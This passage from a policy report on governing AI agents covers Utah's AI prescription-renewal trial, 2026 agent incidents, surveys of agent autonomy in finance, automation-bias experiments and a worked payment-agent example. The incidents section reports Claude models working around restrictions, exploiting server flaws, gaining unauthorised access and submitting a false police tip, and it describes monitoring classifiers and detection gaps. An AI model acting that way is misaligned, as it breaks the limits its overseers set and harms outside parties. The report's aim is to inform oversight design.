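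After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found ways that a malicious user might exploit the system, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no robust evidence of benefits yet. Doctors were approving every renewal, so the lack of serious incidents is reassuring about the supervised trial but is little evidence of how safe the system would be on its own.

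### Objections from doctors and pharmacists

The state's medical board learned of the trial only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients could otherwise stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. Its chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months.

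The next day, the state refused to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stated that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that a doctor still checked every renewal. The last point answers the call for immediate suspension but not the board's main concern about what happens when the doctor's check ends. The state has since set up a working group with the board, which now comments on new proposals before approval.

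Pharmacists pointed out that Doctronic's system, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug (Drug Topics (2026)).

Members of the medical and pharmacy boards also criticised particular medicines on the list. The Office removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache remedy containing butalbital. It proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. These are sensible approval triggers. The changes also suggest that the board had a reasonable argument for consulting doctors earlier, since the original list included flecainide even after expert review.

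The Office's best defence is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the critics imply. Doctors covering for colleagues approve some with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the last quantity dispensed, without a doctor's permission. The Office also cites an estimate linking missed medication to 125,000 American deaths a year, although trouble renewing a prescription is only one reason people stop taking their medicine.

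The Office accepts that these comparisons don't fully justify the trial, because a pharmacist sees the patient and may know their history. It considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free consultation, but chose to have the company recommend these steps and record why patients decline. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude them. This compromise is reasonable while doctors approve every renewal, but harder to defend for phase 3. The Office could let patients without records use the system but still require a doctor to approve their renewals.

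### Federal medical device law

A state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software intended to diagnose or treat disease can be a medical device, and many devices need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Perrone reports that the agency plans a hands-off approach.

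Whether the system is a medical device may depend on the phase of the trial. Since 2016, federal law has excluded from the definition of a device some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its advice. In phase 1, Doctronic could argue that its system advises the doctor who approves the renewal, although it also deals directly with patients. That argument largely disappears once the system issues renewals itself, which makes the system more likely to be a device.

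Federal law also requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed to administer the drug. Putting a doctor's name on each renewal may satisfy the wording, but it is unclear whether a doctor who never saw the request has prescribed the drug.

These questions became more pressing in September 2026, when Utah began a trial in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. Doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients, and the system then issues them on its own for 500 more, with daily reviews afterwards. It chooses creams from a fixed list, partly based on photos of the patient's face. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) whether the system is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before the trial, and whether an AI tool may prescribe at all. Utah's agreement with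 Doctronic makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

Texas, Arizona and Delaware have also created sandboxes, according to Hooper Lundy, and these have the same limit. A bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would let AI developers get waivers from federal rules for up to ten years.

### An exemption and an unchanged duty

Utah's sandbox law provides for two kinds of agreement. A regulatory mitigation agreement lets a company use AI despite a rule that might prevent it, whereas a "joint interpretation agreement" clarifies how a rule applies to AI, according to the Utah Legislature. Joint interpretation is closer to the British financial regulator's approach of applying existing duties to agents. But clarifying a rule can't allow an agent to do a task that the rule reserves for a licensed person.

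A British bank needs no special permission to apply its existing duties to an agent, and those duties have no end date. Utah's exemption, by contrast, covers only Doctronic, for one task and a limited period. If Doctronic breaks the terms or the agreement ends, the original prohibition applies again. A rival would need its own agreement even if its system were safer, and permanent permission would require the legislature or the licensing agency to change the rule.

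## Incidents and data on limits, monitoring and human approval

The frameworks for AI agents differ in legal force, but all mainly advise limiting what an agent can do, monitoring it, and requiring a person's approval for risky actions. Two incidents in 2026 tested parts of this advice. One happened at an AI developer, mostly while it was testing its own models, and the other was a crime, so neither is typical of agents doing ordinary office work. Surveys, usage data and experiments on human reviewers are better evidence about that kind of work.

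### Claude's actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these actions into four categories. Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and considered the real-world impact minimal.

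Examples like these don't give a failure rate, because a rate also depends on how many tasks Claude completed without incident. A rate is available for a related case, in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). But the task was to break into something, and the testers had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so the rate should be far lower for an agent that books meetings.

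In the best-documented of the October cases, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and contained a police tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form on 18 July. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

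Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The limits were also only written instructions, whereas Singapore's IMDA advises firms to enforce limits in the surrounding software where they can. A browsing tool that blocked every form submission, except on sites Anthropic had approved, would have stopped the tip even though nobody had thought of police websites.

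A better-worded instruction might not have been enough. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In the case of the false tip, by contrast, Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though the police still received the false statement.

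Human approval didn't protect the police either. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, so nobody there can have knowingly approved it in July.

### Why detection took so long

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip its model had submitted and about nine more to tell the Philadelphia police, a total of nearly three months. The police, who described the delay as two months, called it "unacceptable". Anthropic said it shared the finding as soon as it had finished its technical review. Nine days is a long time to wait after learning that a model has sent false information to a murder investigation, but most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip.

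Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) helps explain how a company can miss its own agents' actions. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. The search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts.

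It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. At one minute per transcript, this review would have taken people more than 150,000 hours, so monitoring on this scale has to be automated.

In all four incidents, the company that built the tests had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it anyway. Nobody had checked the limit that everyone was relying on, although they could have done so simply by trying to open a public website from inside the test environment.

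After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing Claude's training, moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems and running some evaluations offline. It built tools that blocked every case in the report in tests. Blocking those cases is a good minimum, but it is weak evidence that the tools would block new ones, because the developers knew what the tools had to catch. Anthropic acknowledged that training alone isn't yet sufficient.

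One of Anthropic's newer controls resembles the checkpoint in Singapore's SAFR paper. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious) that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That would have been the right design for the four security incidents, but it wouldn't necessarily catch a false tip, since the agent that sent the tip was supposed to be on the open web and used the form in the ordinary way.

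Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many cases its searches missed, or how often Claude does similar things for customers whose transcripts nobody has searched. Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. A selection effect also skews comparisons between developers, because one that searches its records and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither.

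### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI has blamed North Korean hackers. Binance published its initial account on 3 November. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026; the sum in the title is in Singapore dollars) reports that the operation began in June. The hackers used a bogus job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to compromise two engineers' computers, then used a third engineer's computer to take the money. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) also lists a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools among the steps.

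This theft matters for agent governance because of the AI tool, but the tool was one of several steps in the attack. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the rest of the attack needed no AI. That seems right, since fake job interviews and infected software are old methods. A company that banned AI tools in response to the theft would still be exposed to them.

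The clearest failure was in limiting and stopping the withdrawals. Hackers were still taking cryptocurrency nearly four hours after the first theft, while Binance was trying to lock down its systems. Either Binance had no effective cap on total withdrawals, or the hackers got around it. A cap that paused all large transfers once the total passed a set amount would have protected against this theft, provided it ran on a system the hackers couldn't reach. Such a cap would apply whether the instructions came from an engineer, an AI agent or a thief.

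Access rights probably mattered too. Binance has rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). An internal AI tool is valuable to an intruder if it can reach many systems on an employee's behalf. But outsiders can't tell whether narrower permissions for the tool would have prevented the theft, because the hackers also controlled engineers' computers and might have found another route.

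The theft also exposes a weakness in human approval. If the approval request appears on a compromised computer, the hacker can answer it. Approval for large transfers is much stronger if a second person gives it on a separate device.

Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). This is reassuring for customers, but it does not mean Binance recovered the original assets, and few firms could absorb a loss of this size.

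### How much autonomy financial firms give agents

Most financial firms say they give agents much less freedom than these incidents might suggest. The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and others responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which asked detailed questions about agents. Of these 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The table shows what the agents do. A firm can appear in several rows.

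| Use of agents | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting people's decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carrying out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Acting with conditional autonomy, where certain actions need approval | 22% | 23 |
| Starting and carrying out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The second row matters at least as much as the 2% that news coverage emphasised. An agent that refunds any disputed charge under £20 acts within a predefined rule and may issue thousands of refunds without anyone approving them, so whether this is safe depends on the rule.

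Firms were most cautious about using agents for activities such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. No more than 9% expected to do so, even including plans for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that cites the Financial Times.

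Almost all the firms (94%) had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material. Only 24% of firms said they understood third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, 凤凰网 reported. A bank in that position would struggle to detect a change in an agent's behaviour before its customers noticed it.

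The sample is small, the firms reported on themselves, and those most interested in AI may have been more likely to finish a long questionnaire. The two regulators warn that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector.

Other surveys give very different results because they count different things. A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That would be about 58% of all financial firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. Most of the gap probably comes from the word "autonomy", which can cover anything from following a rule to running a trading desk. An earlier Bank of England survey also put fully autonomous AI at one in 50, as The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported. But it counted uses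 of AI and the newer British figure counts firms, so the two numbers don't show that autonomy has stayed the same.

### How often users approve each step

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) examined what users actually do, whereas surveys record what firms believe they allow. It analysed sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before certain actions. Users can choose to approve all actions automatically. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran this way. By about 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

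Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, or in regulators' terms, from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. Alternatively, experienced users may attempt harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. The interruptions do suggest that many people who stop approving actions still pay attention.

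Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. These are rough estimates because Claude classified the calls without data on what happened inside the customers' systems.

The last figure is encouraging for designers of approval triggers. An agent that asks for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about once in every 125 actions if its work resembled this sample. But an agent that makes payments would ask much more often than one that edits code, and even at a rate of 0.8%, a million actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones.

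### Experiments on automation bias

Usage data can't reveal whether people who approve actions are exercising judgement. To measure that, researchers have to plant mistakes and see who notices.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All the doctors had completed about 20 hours of training in AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with access to advice from a language model. One group received sound advice on every case, while the other received advice that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six. The doctors were free to ignore the advice.

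Doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors were qualified, had learned how AI fails and could have reached the right answer themselves, so expertise and training don't remove automation bias.

The trial was small, and its doctors were making diagnoses rather than approving an agent's actions. Half the cases in the second group contained errors, far more than a working agent should produce. Since automation bias grows when a system is usually right, the effect could be larger in practice.

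*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the design of the review task in a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants who checked an AI system's suggestions. Some participants had to correct the mistakes they flagged, which made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered most, with sceptics catching errors more reliably than enthusiasts.

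Many approval systems create this incentive, since approving takes one click and refusing means writing a reason or redoing the work. A firm could avoid penalising careful reviewers by asking for a reason for approvals as well as refusals, and by passing rejected work to somebody else.

A firm that finds its reviewers approving bad requests needs to know why. The reviewers may have too many requests, too little information or too little time, and the remedies can conflict. For example, a longer explanation helps a reviewer who lacks information but hinders one who has only ten seconds to decide.

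### Too many requests

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. At least nine in ten of these interruptions therefore changed nothing, and users learn to expect this. Like the low override rates that Singapore tells firms to look out for, the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve carelessly.

The simplest remedy is to make more actions safe enough to need no approval. When Anthropic staff ran Claude Code inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and websites it can reach, permission requests fell by 84%. This works because the restrictions replace approval as the safeguard. Sandboxing works poorly for actions whose purpose is to affect the outside world, such as paying an invoice.

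A second AI system can also screen the requests. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier that lets ordinary actions through and blocks risky ones. In tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Such a screen is better than approving everything automatically, but it isn't a good replacement for a careful person when a mistake would be serious.

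Hospitals have dealt with this problem for much longer. Their prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals using more than 71,000 alerts. One hospital sorted its alerts by severity, while the other showed them all the same way. Doctors followed 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe interactions, they followed 100% and 34%.

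The first hospital's software didn't allow doctors to override those alerts, so the 100% is less impressive than it looks. The moderately severe alerts are a fairer test, and doctors at the first hospital complied with 29% of them, compared with 10% at the other. Since the researchers didn't assign the alerts randomly, other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap. Still, the study is some of the best evidence for the Financial Stability Board's advice to base approval triggers on risk. It also suggests that the system should block the worst actions outright, which advice on approval tends to neglect.

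### Too little information

Even when an agent rarely asks for approval, its requests can be useless if they leave out important details. If Claude had asked someone at Anthropic whether it could "submit the form on this page", the person might well have agreed. Almost anyone would have refused if the request had included the invented sentence about the murder and the name of the police website. For actions like this, the reviewer needs to see exactly what the agent will send and who will receive it.

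More explanation from the agent doesn't always help the reviewer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) reports experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct. A language model can write a convincing reason for almost anything. The reviewer is better off with evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the original invoice or the customer's email.

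Making people think before they see the AI's answer also helps. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of doing this on 199 people, such as making them decide first or wait for the system's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. A firm could reserve them for a few serious decisions, such as loan refusals, where a reviewer would record their own view of the application before seeing the agent's. Using them for every request would bring back the first problem.

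Some reviewers can't get the information they need at all. For example, reviewers at a bank that relies on its supplier's assurances may have no independent way to check what an agent's log means, however well the screen presents it. The bank then has to address this in its contract with the supplier when it buys the agent.

### Too little time

ProPublica (2023) reported an extreme example in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Software at Cigna, an American health insurer, flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis on the company's list. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, saying the process helped pay doctors faster and didn't deny anyone care because it took place after treatment.

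A doctor was formally in the loop for every refusal, although the system wasn't an AI agent. Reviewing 300,000 decisions takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and 5,000 hours at one minute each, which is about two months of full-time work for 15 people. An organisation that won't pay for those hours has decided against human review, even if its policy requires it. It should either narrow what the agent may decide or properly examine a sample of the decisions.

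How much time people have to respond can also depend on an attacker. The Binance hackers needed only hours, and a person who spots strange withdrawals at midnight has to work out what is happening, find a colleague with the authority to halt the exchange and persuade them to do it. Holding unusually large transfers for an hour would give people some of the time they need, though it would sometimes delay honest customers.

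## One payment agent under general and sector rules

The amount of human review an organisation can sustain is easiest to judge for a specific agent. Suppose a bank runs an agent that reads invoices and makes 2,000 payments a day for its small-business customers. All figures for this agent are illustrative.

A reviewer needs two minutes to compare a payment with its invoice. Approving all 2,000 daily payments would take about 67 hours of staff time, the full-time work of about nine people. If only payments above $500 need approval, and these make up 5% of the total, reviewers would check 100 payments a day, which would take 3.3 hours.

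The agent gets 1% of its payments wrong, or 20 a day. If the errors spread evenly, one falls among the 100 large payments and the other 19 go through without prior approval. None of the 19 exceeds $500, so together they are worth at most $9,500.

Approving the small payments as well would take another 63 hours, or about $1,900 at $30 an hour. As with the insurer's small claims, this may cost more than it saves. Even if reviewers caught all 19 wrong payments, those payments would have to average more than $100 each for the review to save money.

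The trigger also depends on the amount the agent is about to pay, which may differ from the amount on the invoice. A person sees the payment if the agent misreads $48.00 as $4,800, but if it misreads $4,800 as $480, nobody does, and the supplier is underpaid by $4,320.

### When errors cluster or an attacker splits payments

The $9,500 figure is for an average day. Suppose instead that the agent makes no mistakes for 29 days and 600 on the thirtieth, because a popular accounting program has changed its invoice layout. The error rate for the month is still 1%, but about 570 wrong small payments, worth up to $285,000, go out in one day. If they come from only a few customers' accounts, some of those customers may be unable to pay wages that week.

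A random check of 20 small payments, like the insurer's daily sample of claims, would almost certainly reveal the cluster. It would usually miss isolated mistakes, since on an ordinary day, with 1% of payments wrong, it finds nothing about 82% of the time (0.99^20). The bank would also have to hold the small payments until someone had finished the check. Otherwise, a sample taken at 5 p.m. would find the cluster after most of the wrong payments had gone out.

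An attacker can avoid triggering a review by splitting a false $24,000 invoice into 50 false invoices for $480 each. These would make up less than 3% of the day's small payments.

| Arrangement (illustrative figures) | Staff time a day | Wrong payments made without approval | Most they could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every payment | 67 hours | 0 | $0 |
| A person approves payments above $500; errors spread evenly | 3.3 hours | 19 | $9,500 |
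| Same trigger; a month's errors fall on one day | 3.3 hours | 570 | $285,000 |
| Same trigger; ordinary errors plus a $24,000 fraud in 50 parts | 3.3 hours | 69 | $33,500 |

The bank can make splitting harder by applying the trigger to the day's total for each payee, across all its customers. The attacker's second invoice would then bring the total to $960 and require approval. An attacker with 50 bank accounts could get around this, so the bank could also require approval for the first payment to any new payee. If 40 payments a day go to new payees, that adds at most 80 minutes of approval time a day.

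A ceiling on total spending adds protection, but it works better when spending is predictable. IMDA reports that Terminal 3's payroll agent has a ceiling, declared before each run, of the month's base salaries plus a margin. Invoices are less predictable than salaries, so a ceiling for the invoice agent would need a wider margin, which a patient fraudster could exploit.

### What four jurisdictions would ask of it

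In the table, the same agent operates in a bank in each jurisdiction. "Must" marks a binding duty, "expects" marks supervisory guidance, and "advises" and "may" mark everything else. MAS's expectations apply in phases from October 2027.

| | Before launch | In operation | After a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | MAS expects the bank to assess the agent's risk and make someone accountable; IMDA advises narrow permissions and testing | MAS expects monitoring and human oversight; the bank may add SAFR's check before each payment | The bank must tell MAS within an hour of discovering a serious system failure or security breach |
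| United States | The bank must operate safely and lawfully; an examiner may ask about the agent's purpose, risk tier and tests | An examiner may ask about limits, rare but harmful errors, and how the bank would suspend the agent | The bank must follow payment law and its contract; an examiner may ask how it compensated customers |
| United Kingdom | The bank must have an accountable senior manager and, for its smallest business customers, act to deliver good outcomes | It must monitor those outcomes and keep important services within their disruption limits | It must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day |
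| European Union | The bank must assess the technology risk, test the system and register any supplier's contract; the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply | It must authenticate customers, unless an exemption applies, and keep monitoring the system | It must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and report a major technology incident |

None of the four sets the $500 trigger or requires a person to approve each payment. The bank has to choose the trigger and be able to defend it.

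The customers have weaker legal protection than consumers in several ways. Regulation E in the United States covers only consumers' accounts, so contracts and state commercial law decide most disputes about business payments. In Britain, the Consumer Duty protects the smallest businesses that use payment services, but not larger ones. British and European banks can also agree with larger business customers that some protections in payment law won't apply. A bakery could therefore have different rights from its owner if each lost $480 to the same mistake.

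The refund duties in the last column depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, which may depend on how the bank worded the mandate. If a customer allowed the agent to "pay any invoice up to $500", paying a false invoice for $480 was arguably authorised, but not if the mandate covers only invoices that match an order. A bank that wrote the mandate and chose the agent would have a weak case for blaming the customer for the wording or the choice of agent. Customers would still be wise to insist on the narrower wording.

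### Four ways of joining general and sector rules

In Singapore, MAS's guidance for finance adds to IMDA's voluntary framework, which covers every industry. The bank can probably assess the agent once and use the result for both. For a retailer that runs the same agent for its own invoices, only IMDA's framework applies.

Britain extends existing duties to agents without writing new rules, and American bank supervisors mostly do the same. The law firm Ashurst describes British sector regulators as applying existing frameworks flexibly and with increasing coordination. Morrison Foerster notes that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, but that its speed and opacity may make it harder to tell how a requirement applies. The existing duties don't specify, for example, whether $500 is a reasonable trigger.

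Some clauses in the EU's AI Act treat compliance with certain banking rules as compliance with parts of the Act. They don't affect the payment agent, because it has no high-risk duties. If the bank updated the agent to decide whether a sole trader gets an overdraft to cover an invoice, the agent would be evaluating an individual's creditworthiness, and both the high-risk duties and these clauses would apply.

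Utah's medical trial uses a temporary exemption from rules that reserve work for licensed people. A bank already authorised to make payments doesn't need such an exemption to run the invoice agent.

### The case for letting sector regulators lead

Someone who knows the industry has to judge whether the bank's trigger is sensible. A dollar amount is a reasonable basis for approving invoices but useless for renewing prescriptions. A bank supervisor also knows how invoice fraud works, and can examine the agent's records and return the following year.

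*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) suggests that this continuing relationship may matter more than the exact law behind the guidance. It compares guidance based on money-laundering law in Israel, consumer protection in the United Arab Emirates, operational resilience in Britain, and ordinary prudential supervision in Korea and India. Of the 101 instruments it studied, 25 govern a single sector, and these contain 97 of the 382 provisions it counted. Sector rules are therefore already one of the main ways governments deal with general-purpose AI, although these counts do not measure the rules' effects.

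Much of the necessary law also exists already. Baker McKenzie argues that agents move AI "from content into conduct", where the law of agency, tort, contract and computer access already applies, and that accountability generally falls on the company and its people. On this view, the payment agent is a familiar problem, because banks have long been liable for badly run payment software.

A new general law could also make banks do the same work twice. ASIFMA (2026), the securities industry association, asked MAS to rely on its existing frameworks, including its technology risk guidelines, "to avoid parallel, duplicative processes", especially where AI is part of a service that isn't mainly about AI. ASIFMA's members would save money if MAS agreed, but an invoice service is a good example of the duplication it describes, since the bank must test the payment software whether or not a language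 model reads the invoices.

### The case for a general law on agents

Some questions are the same in every industry, and a bank supervisor can't answer them. Suppose the agent pays a $400 invoice to renew a software subscription, and the invoice includes a term that payment commits the customer to another year. Nobody at the customer's company read the invoice. Contract law determines whether the customer is bound, and the answer shouldn't depend on whether a bank, a hospital or a shop runs the agent.

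The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* identifies gaps of this kind in American law. Consumer protection assumes that a human buyer reads the disclosures before buying, and most law on delegation assumes that both parties are legally recognised actors. The article also says that tort law traditionally requires a clear causal link between human intent and the harm. This claim seems overstated, because a bank can be negligent without intending anything. The point about disclosure is much stronger, as the subscription example suggests.

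In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) discuss how European law treats agents, including their classification under the AI Act and the validity of their actions under contract law. They want oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates an agent's steps and tools. In the payment agent, this layer turns an invoice into an instruction to pay. Testing only the language model would miss a fault in this layer, such as sending the same instruction twice.

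Another argument for general rules is that they take less legislative work. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of Britain's approach, favours clear general principles on criminal liability for agents' actions over separate amendments to the Computer Misuse Act, the Fraud Act and dozens of other laws. But it considers sector-specific responses more appropriate in some cases, such as where agents undermine particular economic activities.

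Kolt (2026), in the Notre Dame Law Review, argues that the usual ways of controlling someone who acts for you (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability for them. The proposed AI AGENT Act in the United States would supply a small part of this infrastructure by directing NIST to identify standards for authentication between agents and online platforms.

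Kolt's argument supports shared infrastructure more than it supports a new regulator. An inspector working under a general AI law would be as slow as a bank examiner, while an agent can send 570 wrong payments in a morning.

### Gaps

Relying on sector regulators works only where they exist and act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found no sectoral instruments in ten of the 20 jurisdictions. Older sector laws still apply there, but a business that no regulator supervises, such as the retailer with its own invoice agent, may never have to show anyone the agent's limits.

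General laws also have gaps, and the AI Act's omission of the payment agent is a serious one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scored the reach of five AI regimes, including those of the EU, India and China, from 0 (no provision) to 3 (a specific, enforceable duty). The average score for control over an agent's actions was 0.8. The regimes covered actions through general duties on deployers, a stop button, trading controls and providers' liability, but none imposed a duty to authorise each action. In the paper's medical example, an agent at a health centre in the Indian state of Karnataka can order a confirmatory test without human involvement and still comply with the medical device rules and the other requirements that bind it.

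The scores are the paper's own judgements, and the paper also proposes this kind of authorisation, which is a reason to emphasise its absence. The paper also scored AI regimes. European payment law comes much closer to this kind of authorisation because it normally requires the customer to approve each electronic payment, though banks can skip this for businesses that pay through dedicated systems with equivalent security.

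Whether a general law should require authorisation for every action depends on who or what can give it. If only a person can, the payment agent will need 67 hours of human review a day, and the bank will probably withdraw it or hire people to approve payments without properly reviewing them. If software can check each payment against the mandate, the payee's daily total and the list of known payees, the requirement is practical at any volume. A legislature that wanted to close this gap should therefore require the check and let supervisors decide which results go to a person.

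### Duplication

Sector leadership produces less paperwork for a bank, which already has one main supervisor and one set of records. The company that sells the invoice agent to banks, clinics and shops has more paperwork under this approach, because it may have to describe the same permissions, tests and failures in a different format for each industry. A general standard would save the company much of that work.

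Clauses under which compliance with one regime counts as compliance with another could reduce the burden of complying with both, provided they cover whole duties, but the AI Act's clauses often cover only part of a duty.

A general law that nobody has the staff to enforce would be the worst outcome, since honest firms would pay to comply and careless ones would ignore it. *Regulating AI Agents*, which Kolt co-wrote, criticizes how the AI Act divides monitoring and enforcement, its reliance on industry self-regulation and the resources governments have given it. Sector regulators could have similar trouble, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* says existing regulators might find it hard to scale up enforcement.

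### Agents that cross sectors

Suppose one of the bank's customers is a dental practice. The agent reads a laboratory's invoice for a crown, flags it as a possible duplicate and withholds payment. The laboratory refuses to send the crown, and a patient waits three more weeks in pain. A banking supervisor would see a cautious payment control working as designed, while a health regulator would see a late delivery. The invoice names the patient and describes the treatment, so the case also concerns the data protection authority.

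Sector leadership is weakest here, because each regulator could find its own part of the sequence acceptable. A single AI authority would be more likely to see the whole sequence, but less likely to know how often laboratories send duplicate invoices or how long a patient can safely wait. Joint work between regulators, as in Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, seems better than moving all oversight to one body. It would work only if one regulator had to take the first report and pass it on, and if the agent's records were in a common format that all the regulators could read.

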